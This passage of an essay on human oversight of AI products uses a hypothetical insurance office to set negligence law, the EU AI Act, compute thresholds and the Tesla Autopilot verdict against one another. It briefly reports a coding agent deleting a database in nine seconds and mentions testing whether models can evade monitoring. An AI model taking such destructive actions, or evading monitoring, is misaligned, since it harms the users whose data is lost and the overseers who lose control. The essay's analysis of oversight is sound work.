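The State Bar of California wants more oversight for more autonomous systems, and Article 14(3) of the AI Act lists autonomy among the factors that determine how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Neither mentions capability in this context. The argument for adding it is that as a product takes on harder work, fewer people can judge that work, and its failures become harder to predict from its successes. The argument for considering autonomy is simpler, since nobody reads an autonomous product's output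 before it takes effect. But giving overseers more duties does not help if they have no time to act, as when a coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds. For such products, whoever sets the permissions has to take on the extra duties.

Laux's proposal is probably closest to a common minimum, because it offers general principles as "scaffolding" on which each organisation builds its own arrangements. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, would adjust human oversight and other controls to how severe and how uncertain the risk is. A common minimum gives the overseer a few habits that apply to every product, and the organisation can put the rest of its effort where an error would do the most harm.

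The four positions would give the handler quite different instructions.

| Product | Same conduct for all | Less as reliability grows | More as capability and autonomy grow | Common minimum with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | Read every item | Read a sample | Watch closely, because it files without asking | Read a sample |
| Claims-research assistant | Read every memo | Read flood memos, skip burst pipes | Watch closely, because it does the hardest work | Read a sample, plus every memo on a risky subject |
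| Letter-drafting chatbot | Read every letter | Read most letters | Watch moderately | Read a sample, plus every letter that mentions cover or money |
| Payment agent | Check every payment | Check the fewest | Watch closely, because it sends money | Read a sample, plus a cap and approval above it |

### Reasonable care and Carroll Towing

Negligence law, which decides when people must pay for harm they carelessly caused, has long applied a single standard whose demands vary. Everyone owes reasonable care, and the circumstances determine what that involves. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of preventing it.

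Judge Learned Hand turned these factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. With somebody aboard to notice the leak, nearby tugs could have pumped out the water and kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

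*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He observed that an unattended barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether the same was true at night. The same standard therefore required different conduct depending on the place and the hour.

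The office's review rule is nearly the same comparison. Its cost of a review, *c*, corresponds to *B*, and the chance that a review catches an error, *p* × *d*, corresponds to *P*. The important difference is that negligence law counts harm to other people. The office could leave a claimant's $8,000 out of its own accounts, but a court applying Hand's formula would put it in. (A claimant whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay would usually sue under the policy instead, where the question is whether the insurer owed the money.)

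The formula is much less helpful when nobody knows the error rate. After 100 burst-pipe memos without a mistake, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. With $8,000 at stake, reading one memo costs $15 and prevents an average loss of $6.40 if the rate is 0.1%, but $192 if it is 3%. A handler who skips the memo would be negligent at the higher rate but not at the lower one, and the 100 correct memos are consistent with both. Hand wrote two years later that the likelihood and size of an injury can hardly ever be estimated in numbers.

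A court can partly avoid this difficulty by asking what a reasonable office would have found out. A trial on settled claims is itself a precaution, and a fairly cheap one. The office also could not defend itself simply by showing that no other insurer runs such trials. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, and it rejected the idea that an industry's usual practice determines what counts as reasonable care.

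Safety regulation deals with doubt by weighting the comparison of costs and benefits towards precaution. Teichmann reads the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in light of the ALARP principle, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must keep reducing the risk until a further step would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" meant three times as much, a figure invented for illustration, the office would have to read every letter, because each reading costs $4 and prevents $2 of losses. It could still leave the post unread, because reading it costs $1 an item and prevents only 16 cents of losses. The AI Act does not give a number for acceptable risk. Teichmann points out that setting an acceptable level is especially difficult for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, where it is a political and ethical question.

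### What happens when overseers mix products up

Separate rules help only if the handler applies the right one, and the trust experiments suggest that people often form a single impression of several products. A uniform rule doesn't require her to tell the products apart, but it makes her check work where errors are rare and cost little. In the office's example week, reading everything gained $9,520 and took about 127 hours of staff time, while reading only the memos and payments gained $12,000 and took about 67 hours.

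Under separate rules, the handler might sometimes treat a memo or payment like sorted post and leave it unread. The office would be worse off than under the uniform rule only if she skipped more than about 21% of them. Carry-over may be more likely to make her read carelessly than skip items. If she read every memo and payment but caught 68% of the errors instead of 80%, separate rules would also lose almost all of their advantage.

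But a uniform rule does not protect her from carry-over either. Each week she would read 2,000 items of post, 99% of them correct, and people who seldom find errors tend to miss more of them. If this lowered her detection rate to 68% for all four products, the uniform rule would gain only about $7,000. None of the trust experiments tested whether a uniform rule keeps people more attentive, so there is little reason to assume it does.

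The office can avoid most of the problem by having its software, rather than the handler, choose which rule applies. The software could put the memos and payments in her queue, along with a random sample of everything else. Someone would still have to tell the products apart, but only when setting up the queue, and they could consult each product's page while doing so. If it is unclear which rule applies, for instance after a fallback to another model, the stricter one is safer, because reading an ordinary letter unnecessarily costs the office about $2, while leaving a payment unchecked costs about $70.

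This favours a common minimum with additions, if the organisation decides on the additions in advance. But a busy office may treat the minimum as its whole duty, and even a weekly sample would be excessive for a spelling checker. Teichmann notes that the AI Act puts most AI systems in a minimal-risk class with almost no duties, partly so that regulators can save their resources for serious risks. A common minimum would probably need a similar exemption, so someone would still have to classify the products.

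### Whether the law can measure sophistication

If duties are to grow with a product's sophistication, the law needs a way to measure sophistication. The EU and California already classify AI models by how much computing was used to train them, but these rules apply to developers, not overseers.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the potential for large-scale harm, or "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest this classification, and the European Commission can apply it to models below the threshold.

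California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is mainly about transparency and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In November 2026, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards.

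Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, which is an advantage for a rule meant to apply before release. But the amount of computation used in training is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed this to rapid improvement in training methods.

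If California's way of counting gives the same result, most of that year's Claude models would fall below its threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold and below California's. People also disagree about how much computing the leading models take. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could burden smaller developers. He estimated that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is more than ten times Kaplan's figure for most of the 2026 Claude models.

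OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a good research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the test settings varied.

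Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic proposes testing what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to building new systems. Outside evaluators would be involved. This combination would measure sophistication better than a count of operations, but it would be slower and its results easier to dispute.

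The claims handler would learn little from any of these measures. She could not tell from the computing behind her research assistant that it misreads flood exclusions, and the payment agent could run on a model far below both thresholds and still send $20,000 to the wrong account. For legal purposes, it would be easier to measure what a product may do without approval, since an office's own systems record this. But an organisation could make a product look less autonomous by adding an approval button that someone presses without reading what they are approving.

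### Who answers when oversight fails

American courts are now considering how to divide responsibility between a careless overseer and the company that made the product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

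In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had testified that he trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, partly because he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

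The judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026 that the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

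Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

If the verdict stands, a provider will find it harder to argue that the duty to supervise puts all the responsibility on the user. But the verdict is one jury's decision under Florida's product liability law, about a car rather than office software. A third party harmed by an office handler's carelessness would normally sue the handler's employer, which is liable for what she does in the course of her work. The handler could still lose her job, and a lawyer or doctor in her position could face professional discipline.

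### Blame for errors nobody could catch

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that overseers often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that this one protects the technology and its maker at the human's expense. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and what followed fits Elish's description at least in part. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency.

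One argument for holding overseers responsible is that some could have prevented the harm. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and McGee was looking for his phone. If overseers never had to answer for such lapses, they would have less reason to pay attention. Laux suggests considering liability for overseers' intentional or negligent failures in fields that don't yet have it, and notes that doctors already face it.

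Both arguments can be right about different cases, and the office's tests can help to tell these apart. Suppose the handler fails to look properly at one output in ten, and never catches an error when that happens. If she catches 80% of errors in the memos she does read properly, the chance that a missed error was due to inattention is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

If careful checking catches only 10% of wrong payments, the chance that she was careless is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 11%, barely higher than before the error was found. Missing a wrong payment would then be almost no evidence of carelessness, and an office that disciplined her for it would be punishing her for failing at a task that attentive people usually fail at.

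### Designing oversight for people who fail

Laux argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and limit the damage in advance. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who holds that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for example through elections, independent courts and the division of powers. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

- **Justification:** the organisation gives reasons for using the system and evidence, preferably from experiments, that its overseers can do their job.
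- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not go easy on a client in the hope of more work.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motives matter less.
- **Limited powers:** oversight bodies with comparable technical skill check each other.
- **Accountability:** people affected by a decision can complain, appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

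These principles address both incompetence and bad incentives, such as a workload that leaves no time to form an independent view. They can also conflict, since rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn a system. Group decisions can magnify errors as well as correct them. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux thinks two are too few for pooled judgement to improve accuracy.

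Laux wrote mainly about public bodies and worked from drafts of the AI Act. The six principles come from political theory, not from trials of oversight, and he considers their effect on overseers' competence less certain than their effect on incentives. A small insurance office could hardly rotate its auditors, but it could test the handler before relying on her, have someone outside the claims team check a sample of her reviews, and tell claimants how to appeal to a person who has not seen the AI's memo. These measures don't depend on which product made the error, so they could all go into the common minimum.

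Laux would also give developers some oversight duties, case by case, when a system keeps changing after delivery and its users can no longer oversee it effectively. The research assistant's provider would then have to find out which correct answers an update had made wrong, instead of leaving the handler to discover them in live claims.
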